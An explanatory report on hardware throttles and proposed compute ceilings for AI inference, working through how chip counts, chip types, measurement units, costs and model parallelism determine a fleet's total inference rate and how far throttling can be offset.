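# Per-chip throughput caps and the total inference rate of a fleet of AI chips

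## What a cap on each chip limits, and what it leaves open

A per-chip cap limits how fast a single AI chip may run a model. People propose such caps because they worry about how quickly AI systems act and how many can act at once, and because governments can count and inspect hardware far more easily than software. But an owner can run many chips together, so the total inference rate also depends on how many chips the owner can get.

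AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Their speed is usually given in FLOP/s, arithmetic operations per second. NVIDIA lists its H100, the usual reference chip, at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes that the figure halves without the shortcut, which gives about 10^15 FLOP/s for one H100.

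Developers use accelerators both to train models on data and to run the finished models, which is called inference. A language model processes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Producing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each adjustable number in the model that is used for that token. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that OpenAI's GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so it needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. In theory, one H100 could then produce roughly 1,700 to 10,000 tokens a second. Actual rates are much lower, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses only 5% to 30% of the available arithmetic.

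### Why anyone would slow a chip down

A throttle is a mechanism in a chip's hardware or firmware that holds its speed below what it could reach. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues studied how a designer might build one. They simulated an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, and restricted its memory resources but not its arithmetic units. Multiplying the delay of the L2 cache (a store on the chip that all its cores share) by eight cut the speed of a typical token-generating computation by 80% but barely affected the computation that reads a prompt. Shrinking the same cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt reading but barely affected token generation.

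Their design lets an authority turn the throttle on and set its depth while the chip is running, through controls that software cannot reach. A permanent cap could use the same parts and leave them on. So far, this has only been simulated. Related proposals build on what chips already contain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND analysis which found that the H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, to which a manufacturer could add logic enforcing a licensed maximum. The paper also cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms are at low readiness, with no working prototypes.

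According to Ma and Forzani, a throttled system must either take longer to do the same work, which gives people time to investigate, or switch to a weaker model. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made the related argument in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) that people cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs far faster than they do.

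Aguirre estimates human thought at around 7 tokens a second, and Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute comes to about 8. NVIDIA cites an April 2026 benchmark in which H100s served GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, at 66 tokens a second to each user. If the 80% cut from the Princeton simulation applied here too, each user would get about 13 tokens a second, less than twice the human pace.

The number of copies of a model running at once is also a concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. A throttle slows each copy, though the owner may be able to recover some speed by spreading a copy over more chips. It doesn't limit the number of copies, which depends on the size of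 the fleet, meaning all the chips one party controls.

### Aguirre's ceiling

Existing rules mostly do not regulate inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the computing thresholds in the EU AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and the UK's emerging code of practice. All of them apply to the computation used in training, and none puts an obligation on inference.

The chapter *How to not build AGI* in Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls for hard limits of 10^27 operations on the computation that goes into any model output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes its outputs. Governments could adjust either number. The essay's *Appendixes* place a model above either limit in the highest risk tier, where training and deployment are prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap. The limits are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence.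 Aguirre concedes that a computing limit is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AI capable of serious social disruption.

To apply a ceiling on a rate, one needs to know what to count. Aguirre first defines Output Compute: all the computation that could have affected a given output, including the model's training and the work of any other models that fed into it. His Inference Compute Rate is how fast that quantity grows from one output to the next:

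Inference Compute Rate = (Output Compute of the new output − Output Compute of the previous one) ÷ time between them

Training appears in both terms, so it cancels out. A model that needs 500 billion operations per token and writes 100 tokens a second in a single conversation runs at 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is two million times below the ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s. A system gets near the ceiling only when an enormous amount of computation feeds into the same stream of outputs, as might happen if a huge number of agents worked on one problem and read each other's results.

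For a model running steadily, the *Appendixes* suggest using the total speed of the cluster doing the inference as an approximation. This works when the whole cluster is busy with one job, but it works badly when the cluster serves a million separate users, because each conversation depends on only a small part of the hardware. A regulator would have to choose whether to treat such a cluster as a million small systems, following the definition, or as one large system, following the approximation.

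The ceiling is also much higher than the one Aguirre had in mind earlier. His 2024 essay left the number open but used 10^16 FLOP/s as an illustration, because he reckoned that matching the speed of human text processing takes 10^15 to 10^16. The 2025 figure is ten thousand times that. (One of the calculations behind the earlier range looks wrong. It uses a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token for GPT-4, which at two operations per parameter would mean 280 trillion active parameters. "Trillion" was probably a slip for "billion".)

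### From FLOP/s to chips

At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, the ceiling of 10^20 corresponds to 100,000 chips.

Aguirre attaches stricter checks at a much lower level. Hardware in a cluster with high-speed connections and a capacity of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and each request would include data about the chips' activity. Companies would also have to report models that run above that rate. By the same conversion, 10^18 FLOP/s is 1,000 H100s. A footnote in *Keep the Future Human* gives the same figure and equates it to about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, worth roughly $5 million.

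These conversions are approximate because they depend on the number format and on how much of each chip's capacity is used. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so under a rule that ignored the number format, about 50,000 H100s could reach the ceiling. Aguirre's 2024 essay suggests standardising on 16-bit operations, while US export rules weight each operation by its bit length. The 10^18 threshold concerns what a cluster is *capable* of, whereas the Inference Compute Rate, read literally, concerns computation that took place. If 5% to 30% of its arithmetic capacity were in use, a system would need roughly 330,000 to 2 million H100s to perform 10^20 16-bit operations in a second.

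Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI ran its models in 2025 on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, which performed about 10^25 operations a day. That is about 1.2 × 10^20 per second, almost exactly Aguirre's ceiling. Epoch AI equates this to the token output of around 7 million human workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. So if the ceiling applies to operations performed, a single system could lawfully do about as much inference as all of OpenAI did that year.

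### Chip, system and party

A speed limit can apply to a chip, a running AI system or a party, and much of the confusion about caps comes from mixing up the three.

A throttle applies to an individual chip. It needs no information about other chips and works the same way whether the chip is alone in a laboratory or among a hundred thousand others.

Aguirre's ceiling applies to a system, by which he means connected neural networks and the software around them. One tool he suggests for enforcing it is a list, fixed in each chip's hardware, of the other chips it may connect to. If these lists confined H100s to closed groups of 1,000, no connected cluster could exceed 10^18 FLOP/s, but each chip would still run at full speed.

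A party is a company, a government or anyone else who controls chips, and its fleet includes the chips it rents. Including rented chips matters a great deal for the largest AI developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Aguirre's plan would have hardware custodians report the total computation performed on their hardware, which could help a government see how much a party was running. However, his 10^20 FLOP/s figure does not cap that total.

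Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, that is 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. OpenAI could divide such a fleet into seventeen separate systems of 100,000 chips and run each one at the ceiling without breaking any limit, though together they would compute at seventeen times the rate permitted for one system. Only about half of OpenAI's computing power went to inference in 2025, so eight or nine systems would be closer to its actual use, but the company could choose to change that share.

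The same thing can happen at the lower threshold. Suppose a party builds 1,000 clusters of 900 H100s. Each cluster can perform 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, just too little to need the governor's permission, and together they reach 9 × 10^20. If the clusters exchange results, even over a slow link, Aguirre's definition of Output Compute makes them one system, which may be far over the ceiling. But the stricter verification applies only to clusters with fast internal connections, so the governor might never learn of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which considers limits on operations enforced by the chips themselves, also lists splitting tasks as a remaining way around them.

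How much this matters depends on the danger. If it is one very large system improving itself, Aguirre's ceiling has the right target, and seventeen smaller systems may be acceptable as long as they really are separate. But the number of systems matters as much as their size if the danger is how much AI labour one company or state can direct.

### The product

For a fleet of identical chips, the relation is simple. The total inference rate is the number of chips times the rate of each:

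R = N × r

Here R is the total rate, N the number of chips and r the rate per chip. (A fleet with several kinds of chip needs a separate product for each kind.) If the chips are divided evenly among separate systems, N is itself a product:

R = S × n × r

where S is the number of systems and n the number of chips in each. A throttle limits r. Aguirre's ceiling limits n × r, the rate of one system, and leaves S free. To limit R, a rule has to reach all three factors, whether by capping the party's total directly or by capping both the rate of each chip and the number of chips.

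If each chip's throughput is capped at c, a fleet of N chips can run inference at a total rate of at most N × c. However small c is, the total is bounded only if N is also limited. Limiting N alone is not enough either, because the owner can replace old chips with faster ones.

Suppose an owner has 10 chips, each running one AI agent at 100 tokens a second, for a total of 1,000. A new rule limits every chip to 20 tokens a second, and the total falls to 200. If the owner then buys 40 more of these limited chips, the total returns to 1,000, but it now comes from 50 agents, each running at a fifth of the original speed. If the rule had also limited the owner to 10 chips, the total would have stayed at 200.

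## Calculating the total inference rate of a mixed fleet

Large fleets usually contain several kinds of chip, because owners keep running old chips after they buy new ones. A throttle might apply to only some of them. To find the fleet's total inference rate, calculate the rate of each kind separately and add the results:

R = sum of n × c × u

The sum has one term for each type of chip. In that term, n is the number of chips of the type, c is the rate at which one of them runs while it is working, and u is the share of the time it spends on inference, from 0 to 1. The steps are:

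1. List every type of chip the party controls, including rented chips, with the number of each.
2. Find c for each type. For a throttled chip, c is the per-chip cap, unless the chip is too slow to reach the cap anyway. For an unthrottled chip, c is the full rate. Use one unit and one number format throughout.
3. Multiply c by n and u.
4. Add up the terms.

For example, a party might have 1,000 throttled chips that each generate 500 tokens a second and are busy 80% of the time, and 200 older chips that each generate 2,500 tokens a second and are busy half the time. The throttled chips contribute 400,000 tokens a second and the older ones 250,000, so the total inference rate R is 650,000 tokens a second.

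An estimate of what a fleet does today should use the actual share for u, but a test of whether a limit will hold should set u to 1, because the owner can raise u without acquiring more chips. The party in the example could reach 1 million tokens a second by keeping its chips busy. OpenAI, which used about half its computing power for inference in 2025, could likewise have roughly doubled its rate.

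### Model copies, and why their rates add

A fleet runs many copies of a model at once, each on a small group of chips with enough memory to hold the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, too much for a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the minimum at around ten chips for some of the best models of the time. They expected larger groups to be more efficient, up to perhaps 128 chips, but noted that there is little public data on large inference clusters.

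More recent set-ups fall in or near that range. LMSYS, the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, ran the large Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a single server of H20s (*Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, 2026). The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, has far less arithmetic capacity than the H100 but slightly more memory bandwidth. For high total output, LMSYS spread the writing work over 16 chips. Nvidia's GB200 racks link 72 chips closely enough to work as one group.

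Chips that keep the model in fast on-chip memory need much larger groups. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists 128 gigabytes of memory for a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips, so Llama 3.1 405B would need seven racks at 16 bits per parameter.

The inference rates of separate model copies add up because each copy handles its requests independently. If each copy uses 16 H100s, 10,000 H100s can run 625 copies. Another 10,000 would run another 625 and double the total rate, as long as there are enough requests for all of them.

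The copies don't have to be near each other either. Scher and Thiergart calculated that a group of 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B needs to receive about 85 kilobytes of text a second, even when nearly all its work is processing input. Training the same model across several such groups in the ordinary way would require each group to send 131 gigabytes a second, about 1.5 million times as much. So an owner whose chips are spread across many small sites may struggle to train a large model but can still use nearly all of them for inference.

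Rates don't simply add within a copy, because the chips in a group exchange data for every token and one throttled chip can slow down fifteen unthrottled ones. An owner with a mixed fleet would therefore normally build each group from one type of chip, and the formula assumes this. The formula also ignores leftover chips. A site with 20 chips can run only one 16-chip copy, and the other four sit idle unless the owner has a smaller model for them.

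### The choice of unit

The rate c can be in FLOP/s, TPP, bytes of memory read per second, or tokens per second. FLOP/s is the easiest to find because manufacturers publish it for nearly every chip.

TPP, or total processing performance, is the score that US export controls use. The definition appears in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

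TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count that as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. TPP therefore equals the data-sheet rate in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) times the bit length. The rule uses "dense" rates, which exclude the sparsity shortcut, and sums them over all the processing units on a chip. If different number formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

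The H100's dense 16-bit rate is about 990 TFLOP/s, which gives a TPP of 15,832. At 8 bits, the chip does twice as many operations per second at half the bit length, so the TPP is the same. Using the headline rate, which assumes sparsity, would give 31,664.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | TPP | Operations per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 2.04 | 4,992 | 153 |
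| H100 SXM | 990 | 3.35 | 15,832 | 295 |
| H100 NVL | 835 | 3.9 | 13,368 | 214 |
| H200 SXM | 990 | 4.8 | 15,832 | 206 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 2,368 | 37 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 36,000 | 281 |

The A100's rates come from NVIDIA's *a100 datasheet*, the H100's and H200's from NVIDIA's product pages, and the B200's from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The H20's come from a trade press article, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The TPP scores and the last column are calculated from the other columns.

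An inventory has to record the exact version of each chip, because versions differ in speed. The NVL version of the H100 has 16% less arithmetic throughput than the SXM version and 16% more memory bandwidth. The A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory reads 1.56 terabytes a second, while the 80-gigabyte version reads 2.04 terabytes a second.

The H200 has the same arithmetic throughput as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth. Totaling a fleet's FLOP/s or TPP leaves out this improvement, which matters because of how language models use a chip.

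### Reading and writing

To generate one token, a chip has to read every active parameter from memory and do about two operations with each. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so this is roughly one operation per byte. An H100 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The operator can use them more fully by serving many conversations together. With 50 conversations, the chip uses each byte it reads for 50 tokens. The chip also processes the tokens of a prompt together, so a 2,000-token prompt gives roughly 2,000 operations per byte.

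The last column of the table gives the number of operations per byte above which arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits the chip. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts it at about 214 for the H100 NVL. Reading prompts usually takes more operations per byte than this, so arithmetic limits it, while writing answers usually takes fewer, so bandwidth does.

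The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at only 37 operations per byte. In this simple model, an H20 generates tokens 19% faster than an H100 when each serves up to 37 conversations. The two are equally fast at about 44 conversations, and the H100 is nearly seven times as fast at 295 or more. The model omits the data a chip stores about each conversation, which the chip must also read for every token. Bandwidth is therefore more likely to be the limit when conversations are long. The same is true for AI models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because each parameter read then serves fewer conversations.

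LMSYS's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives an example of bandwidth-limited inference. With a single request, the H20 server generated 271 tokens a second, compared with a reported 384 for B300s, a much newer Nvidia chip. The B300s were only 1.4 times as fast, although the B300 has about 15 times the H20's 8-bit arithmetic throughput.

Regulators have begun to use both units. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second eligible for case-by-case approval for export to China. The H200 meets both limits, while the B200 meets neither.

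Bandwidth is a poor unit for chips that hold the model in on-chip memory. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* lists a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second for Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate. One WSE-3 equals about 6,300 H100s in bandwidth but only about 63 in arithmetic speed. The January 2026 rule would instead rate the WSE-3's bandwidth very low, because it counts only the bandwidth to separate memory chips.

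### One fleet in two units

Suppose a party controls 10,000 H100s, 20,000 A100s and 50,000 H20s, all unthrottled and in constant use, so that u is 1.

| Chip | Number | Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | Share | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 10,000 | 9.9 × 10^18 | 42% | 33,500 | 12% |
| A100 | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10^18 | 27% | 40,800 | 15% |
| H20 | 50,000 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 31% | 200,000 | 73% |
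| Total | 80,000 | 2.35 × 10^19 | | 274,300 | |

The H20s supply 31% of the fleet's arithmetic throughput but 73% of its bandwidth. The fleet's total TPP is about 377 million. Each chip type's share of TPP equals its share of FLOP/s, because a chip's TPP is its 16-bit rate times 16.

The difference affects how well a throttle appears to work. If a throttle cut only the H100s, reducing both their arithmetic speed and their bandwidth to a fifth, the fleet would lose 34% of its arithmetic but only 10% of its bandwidth. A regulator who measured capacity in FLOP/s would think the rule had removed a third of the party's capacity. If the fleet mostly wrote answers for a few users at a time, the true loss would be closer to a tenth.

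### Measured tokens per second

Benchmarks avoid this problem by counting tokens directly. LMSYS has published a series of them for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, mostly with some chips processing prompts and others generating answers. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) covers 96 H100s, which nearly matched the throughput DeepSeek had reported for its own system. *Together with SGLang* (2025) covers H20s at Ant Group, a Chinese company that runs them in very large clusters. The GB200 figures come from the two parts of *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), and the GB300 figure comes from *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026).

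| Chip and date | Prompt length (tokens) | Tokens read per second, per chip | Tokens written per second, per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, May 2025 | 2,000 | 6,540 | 2,790 |
| GB200, June 2025 | 2,000 | – | 7,583 |
| GB200, September 2025 | 2,000 | 26,156 | 13,386 |
| H20, September 2025 | 4,096 | 2,060 | 710 |
| GB300, February 2026 | 128,000 | – | up to 226 |
| H20, August 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | – | 1,060 | 580 |

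For the H100 and H20, these are LMSYS's results per server divided by eight, the usual number of chips in one.

With the same family of models, an H20 generated about a quarter as many tokens as an H100. That is well above the ratio of their arithmetic speeds (15%) and far below the ratio of their memory bandwidths (119%). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wrote in 2025 that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, citing a 2023 estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. That figure almost exactly matches the bandwidth ratio. It may well be right for a chip that serves a few users quickly, but it looks far too high for one that serves as many users as possible.

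The comparison is rough because the H20s had longer prompts, which put them at a disadvantage, and software that was four months newer, which helped them. In theory, the H20 should also do relatively better at writing than at reading, but in these tests it did slightly worse.

The measurements allow a third estimate for the example fleet. The H100s would generate about 28 million tokens a second and the H20s about 36 million. Scaling down from the H100 gives the A100 about 880 tokens a second per chip if scaled by FLOP/s, or 1,700 if scaled by memory bandwidth, so the A100s would add between 18 and 34 million. The total is 81 to 97 million tokens a second, and the H20s' share is 37% to 44%. For a fleet that serves many users at once, FLOP/s gives the better approximation here, though it undercounts the H20s somewhat.

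This total assumes that every chip writes all the time, but something also has to read the prompts. Take a request with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. At the H100 rates above, it needs 0.31 seconds of one chip's time for reading and 0.18 for writing, 0.49 in all. Averaged over both jobs, each H100 then produces about 1,030 tokens of answer a second, little more than a third of the benchmark figure. In general:

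chip-seconds per request = prompt tokens ÷ reading rate + answer tokens ÷ writing rate

Long prompts reduce output much further. With prompts of 128,000 tokens and answers of 8,000, LMSYS got at most 226 tokens a second from each GB300, compared with 13,386 from each older GB200 with short prompts. Part of that gap may come from how LMSYS counted chips, because the higher figure covers only the chips that generate answers. A rate in tokens per second is therefore hard to interpret without the model, prompt length and answer length.

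### Where the estimate goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to assume that chips reach their peak figures in practice. Bandwidth comes fairly close to its peak in simple tests. In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026), a large memory copy on an H200 reached 86% to 90% of the quoted figure. However, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that H100s running language models with one request at a time reached only 19% to 31% of the speed that their peak bandwidth implies.

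Slower chips came closer to their peak. The median was 26% of peak for the H100 and 28% for the A100, but 69% for the L4, a small Nvidia chip with a bandwidth of 0.3 terabytes a second. On their data sheets, the L4 has 9% of the H100's bandwidth, but when each figure is multiplied by the chip's median, the L4 reaches about 24% of the H100. So a sum of peak figures can understate what small chips contribute, at least when they serve one user at a time.

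Peak arithmetic rates also overstate throughput. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 74 billion operations. At its 16-bit peak, the example fleet could in theory generate 318 million tokens a second, more than three times the estimate from measurements. An estimate based on peak rates therefore has to be scaled down, for instance to Epoch AI's range of 5% to 30% of peak. Measured tokens per second already include this loss, so scaling them down too would count it twice.

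Idle time belongs in u, because benchmarks keep the chips fully loaded. An operator that buys enough chips for its busiest hour will have some idle at night, unless it finds other work for them. Chips in storage or under repair count towards n but produce nothing.

Mixing up number formats can cause errors of a factor of two or more. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* gives the H100 about 1,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, but NVIDIA's figure is 3,958 with sparsity, or 1,979 without. The paper seems to have used the 16-bit rate. It also lists NVIDIA's new Rubin chip at about 50,000 TFLOP/s, which is a 4-bit rate. A Rubin is about 13 times as fast as an H100 by TPP and about six times as fast by bandwidth, but comparing its 4-bit rate with the H100's 16-bit rate makes it look 50 times as fast.

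Switching to numbers with fewer bits raises output, but by less than the peak rates suggest. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports that 8-bit numbers raised the H100's token generation speed by less than 25% on a small Llama model, although they double the chip's peak rate. Intel's Gaudi 2 gained around 50% and roughly matched the H100, despite a much lower peak rate. On the GB200, LMSYS measured 9,087 tokens a second with a mix of 16-bit and 8-bit numbers and 13,386 with a mix of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, a gain of 47%.

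Better software can raise the output of the same hardware. LMSYS's figure for the GB200 rose from 7,583 to 13,386 tokens a second between June and September 2025, partly because of the shorter numbers. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* reports that a single software release in December 2025 raised the output of B200s by up to 1.8 times when they served only a few requests at once. At that load, the chips had spent much of their time waiting for work from the software. They were already nearly saturated with 64 or 128 requests at once, where output rose by 3% and 16% respectively.

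An estimate in tokens per second can be out of date within months. An estimate in FLOP/s or TPP stays accurate for the life of the chips, but the token rate it corresponds to keeps rising, so a regulator who sets a limit in those units would have to lower it periodically to keep token output constant.

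## Making up the lost rate with more throttled chips

If a throttle slows an owner's chips, the owner can try to make up the difference by buying more of them. When each throttled chip runs at a fraction f of its full rate, N of them together run at N × f times the rate of one unthrottled chip. Setting N × f equal to 1 gives the number of throttled chips that replace one unthrottled chip:

replacement ratio = 1 ÷ f

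At half speed the owner needs two chips, and at a fifth of full speed five.

If the cap is a fixed rate, f depends on how fast the chip would run without it. Under a cap of 500 tokens a second, a chip that could generate 2,500 runs at a fifth of its speed, a ratio of 5. For a later chip that could generate 10,000, the ratio is 20. The owner gains nothing from the later chip's extra speed, so under a fixed cap it makes sense to buy the cheapest chip that can reach the cap.

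The ratio can also differ between reading prompts and writing answers. In Ma and Forzani's simulation, slowing a cache cut token generation by 80% but barely affected prompt reading, so the ratio was 5 for writing and about 1 for reading. The request in the previous section, with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, took 0.31 seconds of H100 time for reading and 0.18 for writing. If writing took five times as long, the request would take 1.2 seconds instead of 0.49, and the owner would need about 2.5 times as many chips rather than five.

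### What the extra chips cost

Let p be the price of a throttled chip divided by the price of an unthrottled one, and let w be the same ratio for power use. Restoring the original rate multiplies the owner's spending on chips by p ÷ f and their power use by w ÷ f.

Suppose a throttled chip runs at 20% of full speed, costs 60% as much as the unthrottled version and draws 40% as much power. Power falls less than speed because a chip uses some electricity however little it computes. Five throttled chips would match the total speed of one unthrottled chip, at three times the capital cost and twice the power.

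The table shows what this costs in dollars. The $40,000 chip price is Epoch AI's rough figure for Nvidia's B300. The power draw of 1.5 kilowatts, the electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and the four-year life are assumptions.

| | One unthrottled chip | One throttled chip | Five throttled chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative rate | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Purchase price | $40,000 | $24,000 | $120,000 |
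| Power | 1.5 kW | 0.6 kW | 3 kW |
| Electricity over four years | $4,200 | $1,700 | $8,400 |
| Purchase and electricity | $44,200 | $25,700 | $128,400 |

Electricity makes up less than a tenth of the total cost, so doubling it adds much less than tripling the capital cost. Getting the power may be harder than paying for it. An owner who replaced 100,000 unthrottled chips with enough throttled ones to match their rate would need 300 megawatts instead of 150, and a grid connection of that size can take years.

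Floor space is a smaller problem. IFP estimated that a 19-by-115-foot room could hold about 2,700 H20s in ordinary racks with aisles between them. At that density, 10,000 chips take up about 8,000 square feet and 50,000 take up about 40,000, roughly half a soccer pitch. Throttled chips also give off less heat, so the owner could probably pack them more tightly.

The chips running one copy of a model need fast links to each other, but separate copies need hardly any connection. If the throttle doesn't reduce memory capacity, each copy still fits on the same number of chips, and the owner needs five times as many groups of chips, each with its own links. Cables cost the same whether or not the chips are throttled, so networking costs probably rise nearly fivefold.

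Finally, making up the lost rate takes a larger share of the chip supply. A throttled chip takes up as much factory capacity as an unthrottled one if both contain the same silicon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or about 3.9 H100s per chip. Throttled to a fifth of that, the average chip would equal 0.78 of an H100. To match the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, a buyer would need about 2.2 million throttled chips, or 38% of Nvidia's expected sales for the year, compared with 8% if the chips were unthrottled.

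So a single rich buyer could restore its own rate by taking a larger share of the supply, but all buyers together could not do so quickly. If the throttle applied to every new chip and production stayed the same, chipmakers would need five years to produce the inference capacity that one year's unthrottled chips would have provided.

### The price at which buying stops paying

Whether the extra chips are worth buying depends on what their output is worth. Let V be the value of everything one unthrottled chip produces over its life, after all expenses except the chip and its electricity. A throttled chip produces a fraction f of that, so:

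highest worthwhile price = f × V − lifetime electricity

If V is $100,000, the hypothetical throttled chip is worth buying for up to $18,300. At the assumed price of $24,000, it loses money, so the owner does better to let the fleet's rate fall. If V is $200,000, the owner could pay up to $38,300, almost the price of the unthrottled chip. At $24,000, the purchase breaks even when V is about $128,000, nearly three times what an unthrottled chip costs to buy and power.

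The threshold is much lower if unthrottled chips are still for sale. Five throttled chips would then have to cost no more than one unthrottled chip, electricity included, so the price of each could be at most about $7,200, or 18% of the unthrottled price.

A regulator could discourage replacement by charging a levy on each throttled chip. If it takes five throttled chips to replace one unthrottled chip, a levy of $10,000 per chip would add $50,000 to the cost of the replacement. But this would only deter buyers who need to make a profit. A government that wants the capacity for military or strategic reasons, or a company trying to get ahead of its competitors, may value the output far above its market price.

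### Why each conversation stays slower

If each chip runs its own copy of the model, five throttled chips restore the total rate, but every conversation stays at a fifth of its old speed. To raise the single-stream speed (the tokens per second that one conversation or agent receives), the owner has to split each copy over more chips.

In the usual method, tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of each layer of the model. The chips work on their slices at the same time, then exchange partial results and add them up before the next step can start. In *SiFAR* (2026), Taneja, Saxena and colleagues describe two such exchanges per layer for every token. Adding chips reduces the work each one does but slows the exchanges.

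They measured the effect on H200s with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. One chip took 2.73 milliseconds per token (about 370 tokens a second), and eight chips took 1.43 milliseconds (about 700 tokens a second). The eight chips were therefore only 1.9 times as fast as one, and they spent 30% of their time on the exchanges.

Other tests found similar or worse returns:

- Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, ran models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on up to eight A100s. Each added chip still reduced the time per token, but communication could take up 30% to 40% of it.
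- *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) reports that four chips improved the speed of a 14-billion-parameter model by an average of 1.7 times. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, several chips were slower than one.
- In one set-up in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), splitting a model over two chips consistently slowed token generation. In another, it cut the time per token by 27%.

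These tests used chips at full speed. Throttled chips should gain somewhat more from splitting the work, because each takes longer over its share and the exchanges between chips take up a smaller fraction of the time. The SiFAR measurements allow a rough estimate. If a throttle cut the H200s' memory-reading speed to a fifth of normal but didn't affect the exchanges, eight throttled chips would take between 2.8 and 5.4 milliseconds per token, depending on whether the throttle also slowed the chips' other overheads. A single unthrottled chip takes 2.73 milliseconds. Eight throttled chips would therefore be no faster than one unthrottled chip for a single conversation, even though their total rate equals that of 1.6 unthrottled chips.

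Larger models lose less speed to the exchanges between chips when they are split up. Taneja and colleagues removed the exchanges altogether, which makes the output useless but shows how much they slow the model down. On eight chips, the small Llama model ran 43% faster without the exchanges, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B ran only 21% faster.

### A ceiling on speed

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for how far splitting can go. In its simplest form, when reading the model from memory takes up most of a chip's time:

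time per token = 2 × L × k × t × (√N − 1) + M ÷ (N × B)

L is the number of layers, k the number of exchanges per layer, t the delay in passing data from one chip to the next, N the number of chips, M the size of the model in bytes and B the memory bandwidth of one chip. The first term is the time spent on communication, which grows with N, and the second is the time spent reading the model, which shrinks as N grows. At some point, another chip adds more communication time than it saves in reading time, and this limit applies even if the owner doesn't care about money.

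For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer and a delay of one millionth of a second. Under these assumptions, the best group has 26 H100s and generates 234 tokens a second. The table uses the same formula for other group sizes, and for H100s with a throttle that cuts memory bandwidth to a fifth but does not affect the links between chips.

| H100s in the group | Tokens per second, unthrottled | Tokens per second, throttled |
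| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 155 | 35 |
| 26 | 235 | 95 |
| 40 | 225 | 115 |
| 75 | 185 | 130 |
| 150 | 135 | 115 |

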